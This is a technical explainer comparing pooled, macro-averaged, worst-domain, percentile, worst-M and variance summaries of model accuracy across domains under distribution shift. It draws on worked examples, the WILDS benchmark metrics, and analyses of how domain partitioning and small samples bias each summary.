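# Pooled accuracy compared with macro-averaged, worst-domain and percentile accuracy under distribution shift

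## Five ways to summarize accuracy over many domains

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A company may develop tumor-detection software on tissue slides from three hospitals and sell it to a fourth, where technicians stain the slides differently. An ecologist may run a species classifier on photographs from a new camera, with vegetation and lighting that appear nowhere in the training photographs. Accuracy tends to fall in such cases, and the size of the drop varies between hospitals or cameras.

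Researchers test models on data from several *domains*, such as hospitals, cameras, regions or users, each with its own data distribution. They record an accuracy for each domain, which gives perhaps five numbers if the domains are hospitals and over a thousand if they are users. Ranking two models, or deciding whether one is fit for use, requires reducing this list to one or a few numbers, and the method chosen can change which model ranks higher. The problem also arises outside distribution shift. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines whether aggregate benchmark scores in general represent performance across their subdomains.

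### The formulas

Suppose the test set has $D$ domains. Domain $d$ contains $n_d$ examples, and $N = \sum_d n_d$ is the total. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ in domain $d$ is

$$a_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i \in d} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\},$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and the term in the sum equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

**Pooled accuracy** is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly, whatever domain they come from:

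$$A_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{n_d}{N}\, a_d .$$

In pooled accuracy, a domain that supplies half the examples carries half the weight. It is also the only summary here that needs no domain labels, so *NICO++* (2022), an image benchmark for testing on unseen domains, recommends it when the test data are a mixture of unknown domains.

The **macro average over domains** drops the sizes, so that each domain has weight $1/D$:

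$$A_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} a_d .$$

**Worst-domain accuracy** is the lowest accuracy in the list, $A_{\text{worst}} = \min_d a_d$. When the domains are regions, it is usually called worst-region accuracy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy in the same form, but with the minimum taken over groups, which are usually combinations of an attribute and a class label. Waterbirds, a popular test set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds, has four groups: waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land.

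For **tenth-percentile accuracy**, sort the accuracies from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots \le a_{(D)}$, and read off the entry a tenth of the way up:

$$A_{10} = a_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil 0.1\,D \rceil .$$

Among 1,334 users this is the accuracy of the 134th-worst-served user. With ten domains or fewer it is simply the minimum, so the percentile is of interest only when domains are plentiful. (Some software interpolates between neighboring entries and gives slightly different values.)

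**Cross-domain variance** measures how far the accuracies scatter around their macro average:

$$V = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} (a_d - A_{\text{macro}})^2 .$$

Many authors report the square root of $V$, the standard deviation, which is in the same units as accuracy. Lower values are better, but $V$ doesn't show whether the accuracies themselves are high or low, so it is reported with an average. *DGSAM* (2025) argues for reporting both because a high average may come from test domains that resemble the training domains and may hide poor results on dissimilar ones.

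A sixth quantity softens the minimum. The **worst-M average** is the mean of the $M$ lowest accuracies,

$$A_{\text{worst-}M} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} a_{(k)} .$$

Setting $M = 1$ gives worst-domain accuracy, setting $M = D$ gives the macro average, and intermediate values give results between the two. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this kind, called top-M worst-group accuracy, for tuning models on image data with hundreds of groups.

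An invented example shows the arithmetic. Five hospitals contribute the following test patients:

| Hospital | Patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 95% |
| B | 2,000 | 92% |
| C | 1,000 | 90% |
| D | 800 | 85% |
| E | 200 | 60% |

Pooled accuracy is 92.4% and the macro average is 84.4%. Worst-domain accuracy is 60%, and the tenth percentile is also 60% because there are only five domains. The average over the two worst domains is 72.5%. The variance across domains is 0.016, a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points.

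### Averages over domains and averages over classes

The term "average accuracy" is confusing because papers use it for two different measures, and readers have to check which one a results table reports. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods on data with unequal groups, uses it for pooled accuracy, the accuracy over all samples. *NICO++* uses it for the mean of the per-domain accuracies and calls pooled accuracy "overall accuracy".

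There is a second trap. Some averages run over classes, meaning the possible answers, and have nothing to do with domains. The most common is macro F1. For a class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's "$c$" answers that are right, and recall $R_c$ is the share of true $c$ examples that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and macro F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores over all $C$ classes:

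$$F_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad F_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F_c .$$

When macro F1 is used on photographs from many cameras, it gives each species equal weight, so a rare antelope counts as much as a common turkey. Because it pools the photographs from all cameras, it does not weight the cameras equally. A model could fail completely at a camera with few photographs and lose little macro F1, unless that camera was the main source of some species.

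*Change is Hard* distinguishes balanced accuracy, the mean of recall over classes, from adjusted accuracy, the accuracy on a dataset with equally large groups. It also notes that worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy if each class is its own group.

A summary can also combine averages and minima. For each attribute, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) splits the test set into four groups by the attribute's value and the class label, and finds the lowest of the four accuracies. It then averages these minima over attributes and calls the result "worst" accuracy. This average can hide a group with very low accuracy if the minima for the other attributes are much higher.

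### Unseen domains and known subpopulations

Lists of accuracies come from two different problems, for which researchers tend to choose different summaries. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, describe both in one notation. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets whose shifts arose in real applications, such as wildlife monitoring and poverty mapping. Each domain has a fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels, and the training and test data are mixtures of domains with different weights $q_d$:

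$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d .$$

In *domain generalization*, the training and test sets share no domain. For example, the test hospital contributed no training data. The typical aim is a low average error on the test distribution. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion, and the typical aim is a low error in the worst domain. For example, comments that mention a particular religion may make up a small share of the training set for a toxic comment filter, yet the filter should work on them as well as on the rest. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) also describes the use of averages for most kinds of domain shift and the worst case for subpopulation shift.

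Real problems often mix the two. For example, a satellite-image model has to handle images from future years, which no training set contains, in regions that the training set covers. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies another intermediate case, in which the training data contain waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, and the test data add waterbirds on land, a new combination of familiar attributes.

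The habit of scoring unseen domains by an average sits awkwardly with the way theorists state the goal. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, give that goal as finding the model $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f),$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the error rate in environment $e$ (their word for a domain) and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every possible environment. This is a worst-case criterion, and nobody can compute it in a real application, because most of the environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ have supplied no data. The common substitute is to hold out one domain at a time. With $N$ domains in hand, a researcher trains on $N-1$ of them, measures the error on the one left over, repeats this for each domain and takes the mean:

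$$R^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{e_n}\!\left(f^{(-n)}\right),$$

where $f^{(-n)}$ is the model that never saw domain $n$. Each term comes from a different model. The figure therefore grades a training algorithm, and the model that eventually goes into use, trained on all $N$ domains, is none of the $N$ models in the sum.

The convention still has some merit. When the groups are known in advance, the minimum accuracy across them covers every group, but the minimum across a few test hospitals covers only the hospitals that happened to take part.

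### The official metrics of WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each dataset's field to choose its metric. The table lists each dataset's metric and the units in its shifted test set.

| Dataset | Task | Units in the test set | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Animal species in camera-trap photos | 48 cameras | Macro F1 over species |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor in tissue patches | 1 hospital | Pooled accuracy |
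| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | 14 experimental batches | Pooled accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of molecules | 43,793 scaffolds (structural families) | Average precision, mean over 128 assays |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field photos | 21 imaging sessions | Macro average over sessions |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | 16 groups | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | 5 regions | Worst-region accuracy |
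| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images | Urban and rural areas of 4 or 5 countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Star rating from review text | 1,334 reviewers | Tenth-percentile accuracy |
| Py150 | Next token in Python code | 2,471 repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

The first five datasets pose domain generalization and CivilComments poses subpopulation shift. The last four combine them.

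About a third of the camera-trap photos in iWildCam2020 show no animal, and the endangered species that ecologists often most need to count are rare. A model can therefore reach a respectable pooled accuracy by correctly classifying empty frames and common species, so Koh and colleagues made macro F1 the main score. The molecule data are even more imbalanced, with only 1.4% of labels positive. A worst-domain score would be useless for these data because each test scaffold contains exactly one molecule.

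FMoW has far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from elsewhere, but a land-use model should be accurate there too. On PovertyMap, much of a model's overall correlation with wealth can come from simply distinguishing urban from rural areas. Scoring the two separately prevents that distinction from raising the score.

CivilComments has 16 groups, formed by pairing each of eight identities that a comment may mention with each of two labels, toxic and non-toxic. Without the split by label, a filter could have equal accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse directed at the other. The groups overlap, and many comments belong to none of them, so pooled accuracy is not a weighted mean of the group accuracies and the formula above does not apply.

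Amazon uses tenth-percentile accuracy because the aim is consistency across users. This metric comes from federated learning, a way of training models across many people's devices, where researchers routinely report accuracy at various percentiles of users. The test set has exactly 75 reviews from each reviewer, so pooled accuracy and the macro average are identical. Py150 uses accuracy on class and method names because programmers mostly want completions for those, and accuracy over all tokens would mainly reflect commas and brackets.

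Koh and colleagues considered a worst-case score for two datasets and decided against it. GlobalWheat sessions range from fewer than 20 images to 200, which is a reason to weight them equally, but wheat is harder to detect in some sessions, so a worst-session score would partly measure that difficulty. In RxRx1, one of the four cell types has so little training data that scoring by the worst cell type would make the task unrealistic to solve. Camelyon17's test patches all come from a single hospital, so pooled, macro-averaged and worst-domain accuracy are the same, and plain accuracy is a fair measure because the patches are split evenly between tumor and normal.

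### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

*In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different one. The harm from a shift is usually measured as the difference between them, but this can mislead if the new domain is intrinsically harder. When possible, Koh and colleagues checked for this by mixing some data from the test domains into the training set and testing on those same domains. The groups in CivilComments and Amazon were too small for that, so they used average accuracy over the test set as the ID figure and worst-group or tenth-percentile accuracy as the OOD figure. The gap on these two datasets is therefore the difference between two summaries of the same predictions.

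*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. Because every example counts equally, ERM weights domains by size, as pooled accuracy does. Other methods, such as group DRO, try to improve performance on the worst domain instead.

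Training produces many candidate models, which can come from different checkpoints (versions saved during training), hyperparameters (settings) or algorithms. *Model selection* means choosing among them by their score on validation data, which are separate from the training and test data. That score must also summarize performance over domains, so a preference for pooled or worst-domain accuracy can affect which model is chosen for testing. In most WILDS datasets, the validation data come from domains that are in neither the training nor the test set. In iWildCam2020, for example, they are photos from 32 separate cameras. *Domain Generalization* recommends comparing algorithms only under the same selection criterion.

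The last term, *accuracy on the line*, describes a pattern across many models in which a model's ID accuracy largely predicts its OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many different models on one distribution and plotted each model's ID and OOD accuracy as a point. They scaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 1. On many datasets, the points fall close to a straight line. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe how the correlation can turn negative when the data is noisy and the inputs include irrelevant features.

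## What the formulas reward and what they ignore

Any summary of a list of accuracies loses some information, and simple algebra shows what is lost. The algebra is easiest to follow if we treat the accuracies as exact, although accuracies measured on a real test set are only estimates, and poor ones in small domains.

### Four models at five sites

Suppose five sites send 10,000 images to a company that has to choose among four models.

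| | Images | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 6,000 | 95% | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| Site 2 | 2,000 | 90% | 88% | 77% | 50% |
| Site 3 | 1,000 | 85% | 86% | 76% | 50% |
| Site 4 | 800 | 80% | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| Site 5 | 200 | 40% | 66% | 72% | 50% |
| **Pooled accuracy** | | **90.7%** | 87.0% | 77.2% | 50% |
| **Macro average** | | 78.0% | **82.4%** | 75.6% | 50% |
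| **Average of the two worst sites** | | 60.0% | **75.0%** | 73.5% | 50% |
| **Worst site** | | 40% | 66% | **72%** | 50% |
| **Variance (squared points)** | | 386 | 69.4 | 4.2 | **0** |

Model A has the highest pooled accuracy, Model B the highest macro average, Model C the highest worst-site accuracy and Model D the lowest variance. Model C also has the highest tenth percentile, which here equals the minimum. If the task is a yes-or-no question, Model D is no more accurate than a coin toss.

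Pooled and macro-averaged accuracy rank models A and B differently mostly because of the largest and smallest sites. Model A classifies 420 more images correctly than Model B at Site 1, a lead of 7 points, but 52 fewer at Site 5, where it trails by 26 points. Site 1 therefore decides the pooled ranking, while Site 5 decides the macro-averaged one.

### When pooled accuracy and the macro average differ

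Write $w_d = n_d/N$ for domain $d$'s share of the test data. The shares sum to 1, so their mean is $1/D$. The covariance between share and accuracy is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,a) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(w_d - \frac{1}{D}\right)(a_d - A_{\text{macro}}).$$

Multiply out the brackets. The terms with $1/D$ cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and what remains is $\frac{1}{D}(A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{macro}})$. Hence

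$$A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{macro}} = D \cdot \operatorname{Cov}(w, a).$$

The two averages differ only if domain size and accuracy are correlated. Pooled accuracy is higher than the macro average when the model does better in large domains and lower when it does better in small ones. For Model A, pooled accuracy is 12.7 points higher. Site 1, which is large and accurate, and Site 5, which is small and inaccurate, each add 6.8 points to the gap, and the other sites together reduce it slightly.

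Splitting the covariance into its factors shows how big the gap can get:

$$A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{macro}} = \rho \cdot \frac{\text{SD of domain sizes}}{\text{mean domain size}} \cdot \text{SD of accuracies},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between size and accuracy and SD is the standard deviation. In the example the middle factor is 1.04, so the gap can't be much larger than the standard deviation of the accuracies, which is 19.6 points for Model A. A small gap is weak evidence that all is well, because $\rho$ may be near zero while the accuracies vary wildly.

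Pooled and macro-averaged accuracy can also differ by several points on real data. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Only 413 of the 32,561 training records belong to people with doctorates. The classifier was right for 82.2% of people without a doctorate and 69.6% of people with one. Pooled accuracy was 82.1%, almost the same as for people without a doctorate, while the macro average was 75.9%.

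*Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) describes a 1996 version of the identity from economics, in which an industry's productivity, with firms weighted by market share, equals the plain mean over firms plus a covariance term. (The formula has no factor $D$ because the covariance is defined as a sum.) Melitz and Polanec use it to separate improvement inside firms from movement of market share between firms. The same decomposition applies to a switch from Model A to Model B. The macro average rises by 4.4 points and the covariance term falls by 8.1, so pooled accuracy falls by 3.7.

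For a choice between two models, only the differences matter. Let $\delta_d$ be the accuracy of one model minus that of the other in domain $d$. Subtracting one model's identity from the other's gives

$$\delta_{\text{pool}} - \delta_{\text{macro}} = D \cdot \operatorname{Cov}(w, \delta).$$

If two models both do badly at small hospitals, each has a large gap between its pooled and macro-averaged accuracy. But if one is three points better at every hospital, it leads by three points on both measures. The two measures can rank the models differently only when one model's *advantage* depends on domain size, as Model A's does.

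Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. For a difference in means or proportions, *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* states that the average over participants differs from the average over clusters when the treatment's effect depends on cluster size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate this with a treatment whose effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters.

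Kahan and colleagues also list reasons why cluster size and outcome may be related. Large and small hospitals differ in staff experience and quality of care. The relation can also be an artifact of the trial, if clusters that perform better are also better at recruiting participants. A benchmark could have the same problem if well-organized hospitals both take cleaner images and contribute more of them. This would inflate its pooled accuracy for a reason that has little to do with where patients are treated.

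### Worst-domain accuracy as the worst possible mixture

Pooled accuracy belongs to one particular mix of domains, the mix in the test set. After deployment the mix may change. If domain $d$ supplies a share $q_d$ of future images, and images within each domain stay as they were, accuracy becomes $\sum_d q_d a_d$. The lowest value this can take, over all shares that are non-negative and sum to 1, is

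$$\min_{q}\; \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d\, a_d \;=\; \min_d\, a_d \;=\; A_{\text{worst}} .$$

$A_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest accuracy over all mixtures of the domains. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so no mixture has accuracy below $A_{\text{worst}}$, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst domain has exactly that accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state this result for losses, where the minimum becomes a maximum, and use it as the basis for the training method group DRO.

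Worst-domain accuracy is therefore a lower bound on pooled accuracy. Model C's pooled accuracy will stay at or above 72% however traffic is divided among the five sites. The bound doesn't cover a sixth site, or a new scanner at Site 2, which would change the images within that site.

The mixture that produces the minimum is often unrealistic. For example, Site 5 has 2% of the images and is unlikely to supply all of them next year. Mohri and colleagues therefore also allow a restricted set of mixtures. If a planner lists a few plausible mixtures, the lowest accuracy over the list is also the lowest over every blend of them, because accuracy is linear in the domains' shares.

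Another way to rule out the absurd cases is to cap the growth of each domain. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, look for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. When the subpopulations are mixtures of sites, this amounts to letting each site's share grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. Applied to the example, the cap gives the following worst-case accuracies:

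| A site's share may grow by a factor of at most | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | **90.7%** | 87.0% | 77.2% |
| 2 | **86.4%** | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 72.0% | **80.4%** | 74.4% |
| 50 | 40.0% | 66.0% | **72.0%** |

At a factor of 1, the formula gives pooled accuracy. At 50, Site 5 can take over all the traffic, so the formula gives worst-site accuracy. Model A is still the safest choice if no site can more than double its share, and Model C becomes the safest only under shifts that hardly any company would plan for. The worst-site score is therefore a very pessimistic estimate of accuracy when traffic changes. It is more suitable when each site deserves a working model regardless of its share of traffic.

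### Percentiles and tail averages

A percentile does not depend on how low the accuracies below it are. Suppose two models serve 100 users who each supply the same number of examples. Model F is right 70% of the time for ten users and 90% of the time for the other ninety. Model G is right 10% of the time for nine users, 70% for one, and 96% for the remaining ninety.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
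| Pooled accuracy and macro average | 88% | 88% |
| Tenth percentile | 70% | 70% |
| Average of the ten worst users | 70% | 16% |
| Worst user | 70% | 10% |

These models have the same pooled accuracy, macro average and tenth percentile, although Model G is only 10% accurate for nine users. Raising accuracy for those nine users to 69% would not change the tenth percentile. To raise it, a developer would do better to ignore them and work on the user with the tenth-lowest accuracy.

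Finance uses the same pair of measures. *Value at risk* is a percentile of a portfolio's losses, such as the loss exceeded on only one day in a hundred. *Conditional value at risk*, or expected shortfall, is roughly the average loss on the days beyond that point. With accuracies in place of losses, the tenth percentile corresponds to value at risk and the worst-$M$ average to conditional value at risk, with $M/D$ as the fraction in the tail. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete distributions, the case that applies to a finite list of domains.

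The worst-$M$ average is never higher than the accuracy of the $M$th-worst domain, because it averages that accuracy with others that are no higher. If the ten worst of 100 users average 70%, the tenth percentile must be at least 70%. But a tenth percentile of 70% doesn't guarantee that the ten worst users average 70%, as Model G shows. Rockafellar and Uryasev make the same point about portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, where a low conditional value at risk implies a low value at risk. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules to capture losses in the tail.

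A percentile can also fall when the lowest accuracy any user gets rises. Suppose that among 100 users one model fails users 1 to 9 completely, another fails users 10 to 18 completely, and each is perfect for everyone else. Each model has a tenth percentile of 100%, since only nine users fall below it. If a service sends every request to one of the two models at random, 18 users get 50% accuracy, nobody gets less, and the tenth percentile drops to 50%. The average of the ten worst users rises from 10% to 50%, which matches the ordinary judgment that nobody is now shut out completely.

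Li and colleagues connect the tail average to mixtures of domains. They prove nothing new for this step but take over a standard result, which in accuracy terms reads

$$A_{\text{worst-}M} \;=\; \min_{q}\; \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d\, a_d \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le q_d \le \frac{1}{M},\;\; \sum_d q_d = 1 .$$

The sum is lowest when the $M$ worst domains each get the maximum weight of $1/M$ and the others get zero. The worst-$M$ average is therefore the accuracy on the worst mixture allowed by this cap, which requires at least $M$ domains to take part. The only difference from the earlier table of capped growth is that the domains start with equal weights instead of weights by size.

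The choice of $M$, or of the fraction $\alpha$, is a judgment, and it can decide the ranking. When nobody can defend a particular value, Li and colleagues suggest fixing the worst acceptable performance and finding the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it. With equal weights for all sites and a required accuracy of 75%, that size is two sites for Model B, four for Model C and all five for Model A. With a requirement of 70%, it is one site for Model C, two for Model B and four for Model A. This method still requires a judgment, but about the required accuracy instead of the size of the tail, which a hospital may find easier to state.

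Li and colleagues tested their measure on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. They compared four models, each about 60% accurate on images from the training period. One was built on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the other three on networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet dataset. Few images share the same place, year and weather, so accuracies for each combination would be too noisy to be useful. Instead, they trained a second model to predict the loss from such metadata, and averaged the predicted loss over the part of the data where it was highest.

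One of the ImageNet models had the lowest average loss. The CLIP model had clearly the lowest loss in the tail, and its lead grew as the tail got smaller. It was also the most accurate on later images, at 56% overall against 51% to 53% for the other models, and at 38% against 31% to 33% in Africa, the worst region. This is encouraging because the tail measure used only data from the training period. But only one of the four models was a CLIP model, so the result amounts to a single correct pick.

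### Improvements that count as a loss

A summary score should at least be *monotonic*, meaning it should not get worse if accuracy rises in one domain and falls in none. Pooled accuracy and the macro average meet this requirement because any such improvement raises them. Worst-domain accuracy, percentiles and the worst-$M$ average also meet it, but they may stay flat when the improvement happens outside the part of the list they use. Model C's worst-site accuracy would be 72% whether Site 1's accuracy was 78% or 98%.

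Cross-domain variance fails. Suppose that an engineer improves Model C at Site 1 from 78% to 88% and leaves the other four sites unchanged. The variance rises from 4.2 to 29.8, seven times its old value. The derivative shows that this is no freak case:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a_d} = \frac{2}{D}\,(a_d - A_{\text{macro}}).$$

The derivative is positive for any domain with above-average accuracy, so a small improvement there increases the variance, which counts as worse, and a small decline reduces it.

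Model D is the extreme case, with a perfect variance even though all five sites would be better off with Model B or Model C. Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this is harmful when performance itself is valuable, because the disadvantaged groups gain nothing from the others' losses. A strict egalitarian, who values equality above all else, could still defend it, as could someone who expects indirect benefits later, but a hospital seems unlikely to accept a worse tumor detector for either reason.

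Reporting the average beside the variance would expose Model D, but combining the two into one score is riskier. If the score is the macro average minus one standard deviation, Model C scores 73.5 and the version with the improved Site 1 scores 72.1, so the improvement still counts as a loss. This score falls whenever a domain already more than one standard deviation above the mean improves slightly.

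Li and colleagues place monotonicity among four conditions that define a *coherent* risk measure, a concept from finance. Another is convexity, which means that a blend of two models should score no worse than the average of their separate scores. The other two require that adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the score, and that multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the score by the same factor. Means, minima and worst-$M$ averages satisfy all four conditions. Percentiles violate convexity, as the example with random routing showed, and variance satisfies only convexity.

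### Matching the summary to the use

Pooled accuracy is the probability that the model classifies a random test image correctly. The macro average is the expected accuracy at a site drawn at random from the list. Worst-domain accuracy is a floor for every site on the list, and the tenth percentile is a floor for at least nine users in ten. The worst-$M$ average is the mean accuracy across the $M$ worst-served sites. Variance measures how much accuracy differs between sites, which may matter to a regulator concerned with equal treatment, but a site can't use it to predict its own accuracy.

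Kahan and colleagues give medical examples of when each kind of average is appropriate. If a hospital program aims to reduce deaths, the average over patients is of most interest because it measures the effect on the population. If a program aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest, even though it counts all doctors equally and some see far more patients. A company that sells software to individual hospitals has a similar reason to look at the macro average, because each hospital is one buyer.

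The case for pooled accuracy is strong when future traffic will match the test mix and all errors are equally serious. Per 10,000 images, Model A makes 930 errors, Model B 1,296 and Model C 2,276. Choosing B over A prevents 94 errors at the three smallest sites and causes 460 at the two largest. Someone who prefers B has to argue that an error at Site 5 is worse than an error at Site 1, or that a site with 40% accuracy effectively has no working tool. Either argument can be right, but both depend on value judgments and the consequences of errors, which accuracy doesn't measure.

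The assumption that the data match actual traffic is often doubtful. Mohri and colleagues point out that in federated learning a phone's contribution to the training data depends on whether it is charging and has an internet connection, so the mix of data collected may differ from the mix in actual use. They also imagine a service whose data come mostly from expensive phones popular with engineers, while most of its future users own other phones. Pooled accuracy on such data would mostly measure how well the model works for the engineers.

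The full list makes it easy to calculate how far the mix can move before the ranking changes. For each percentage point of traffic that moves from Site 1 to Site 5, Model A's lead in pooled accuracy shrinks by 0.33 points. The lead is 3.66 points, so Model B overtakes Model A once about 11 points of traffic have moved, when Site 5 supplies 13% of the images instead of 2%. A company that knows its customers can judge whether such a shift is plausible.

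If each image's site is known, the software can use Model A at Sites 1 and 2, Model B at Sites 3 and 4, and Model C at Site 5. This combination makes 824 errors, fewer than any single model, and its accuracy at its worst site is 72%. Choosing it requires each model's accuracy at each site, which no single summary preserves.

### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Every summary except pooled accuracy depends on how the data is divided into domains. Suppose Site 1 has six scanners with 1,000 images each, each model's accuracy is the same on all six, and the company decides to treat every scanner as a domain. The predictions and pooled accuracy don't change, but Site 1 now makes up six of the ten domains in the macro average. Model A's macro average rises from 78.0% to 86.5% and Model B's from 82.4% to 85.2%, so Model A now ranks first.

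Merging domains can also change the worst-domain ranking. If Sites 4 and 5 become one hospital group with 1,000 images, their combined accuracy is 72.0% with Model A, 80.4% with Model B and 74.4% with Model C. Model B then has the highest worst-domain accuracy, instead of Model C. Model B's accuracy for Site 5's patients is still 66%, but the summary no longer shows it.

Splitting domains can only lower worst-domain accuracy or leave it unchanged, and merging them can only raise it or leave it unchanged. This is because a domain's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part has an equal or lower accuracy. Splitting or merging can either raise or lower the macro average, the percentile and the variance. If each image is its own domain, every domain has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so the macro average equals pooled accuracy and worst-domain accuracy is 0 for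 any model that makes at least one mistake.

Dividing data by one attribute at a time can hide failures in combinations of two attributes. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age groups or racial groups alone. On FMoW, they found that accuracy looked fairly stable across regions and across years but varied substantially across combinations of the two. FMoW's official worst-region score averages over the years within each region, so it can hide low accuracy in one region in a particular year.

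Mohri and colleagues recommend domains that are fairly homogeneous but still contain plenty of examples. These requirements conflict, because dividing the data more finely makes each domain more homogeneous but smaller. For a phone keyboard, they suggest grouping people by native language, or text by the app in which people type it, instead of treating each phone as a domain. They also suggest clustering users with similar data.

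Li and colleagues' method searches over all subpopulations above a minimum size, so no one has to draw their boundaries by hand. It still requires a list of the attributes that may define a subpopulation, and the choice of attributes strongly affects the result. When the researchers added the correct land-use class to the metadata on FMoW, the worst-case loss of all four models rose sharply, because some classes are far harder to recognize than others. That test is appropriate if a future set of images could consist mostly of the hard classes.

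## How small samples distort each summary

The algebra so far treated each domain's accuracy as known, but luck moves a measured accuracy up or down. If a domain's true accuracy is $a_d$ and its $n_d$ test images are independent draws, the measured accuracy $\hat a_d$ has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\hat a_d) = \sqrt{\frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{n_d}} .$$

At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a domain's measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points with 50 images, 1.8 with 500 and 0.6 with 5,000. These errors largely cancel in an average over many domains, but they bias a minimum, a percentile or a variance in one direction.

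### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a species classifier is right 80% of the time at each of 50 cameras, and a researcher tests it on 50 photographs from each. By chance, it will score 86% at some cameras and 72% at others. The worst-camera score is the lowest of these 50 scores, so it will almost certainly be below 80%, even though the classifier is equally accurate at every camera.

The direction of the error is easy to prove. Whatever the data, the lowest measured accuracy is no higher than the measured accuracy of any particular camera $k$. Its expected value is therefore no higher than $a_k$, and since this holds for every $k$,

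$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_d \hat a_d\right] \le \min_d a_d .$$

When all domains have the same true accuracy $a$ and the same number of images $n$, a normal approximation gives the size of the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_d \hat a_d\right] \approx a - c_D \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

where $c_D$ is the expected value of the largest of $D$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and 50 images per domain:

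| Domains | $c_D$ | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 67% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 63% |

Exact binomial figures for 50 and 500 domains are about one percentage point lower. With more domains, it is more likely that at least one will score very low by chance. Adding images reduces the bias slowly, since halving it takes four times as many images per domain. Splitting a fixed test set into more domains increases the bias because there are more domains and fewer images in each. With 5,000 images, the expected minimum accuracy is 77% for 10 domains and 66% for 100.

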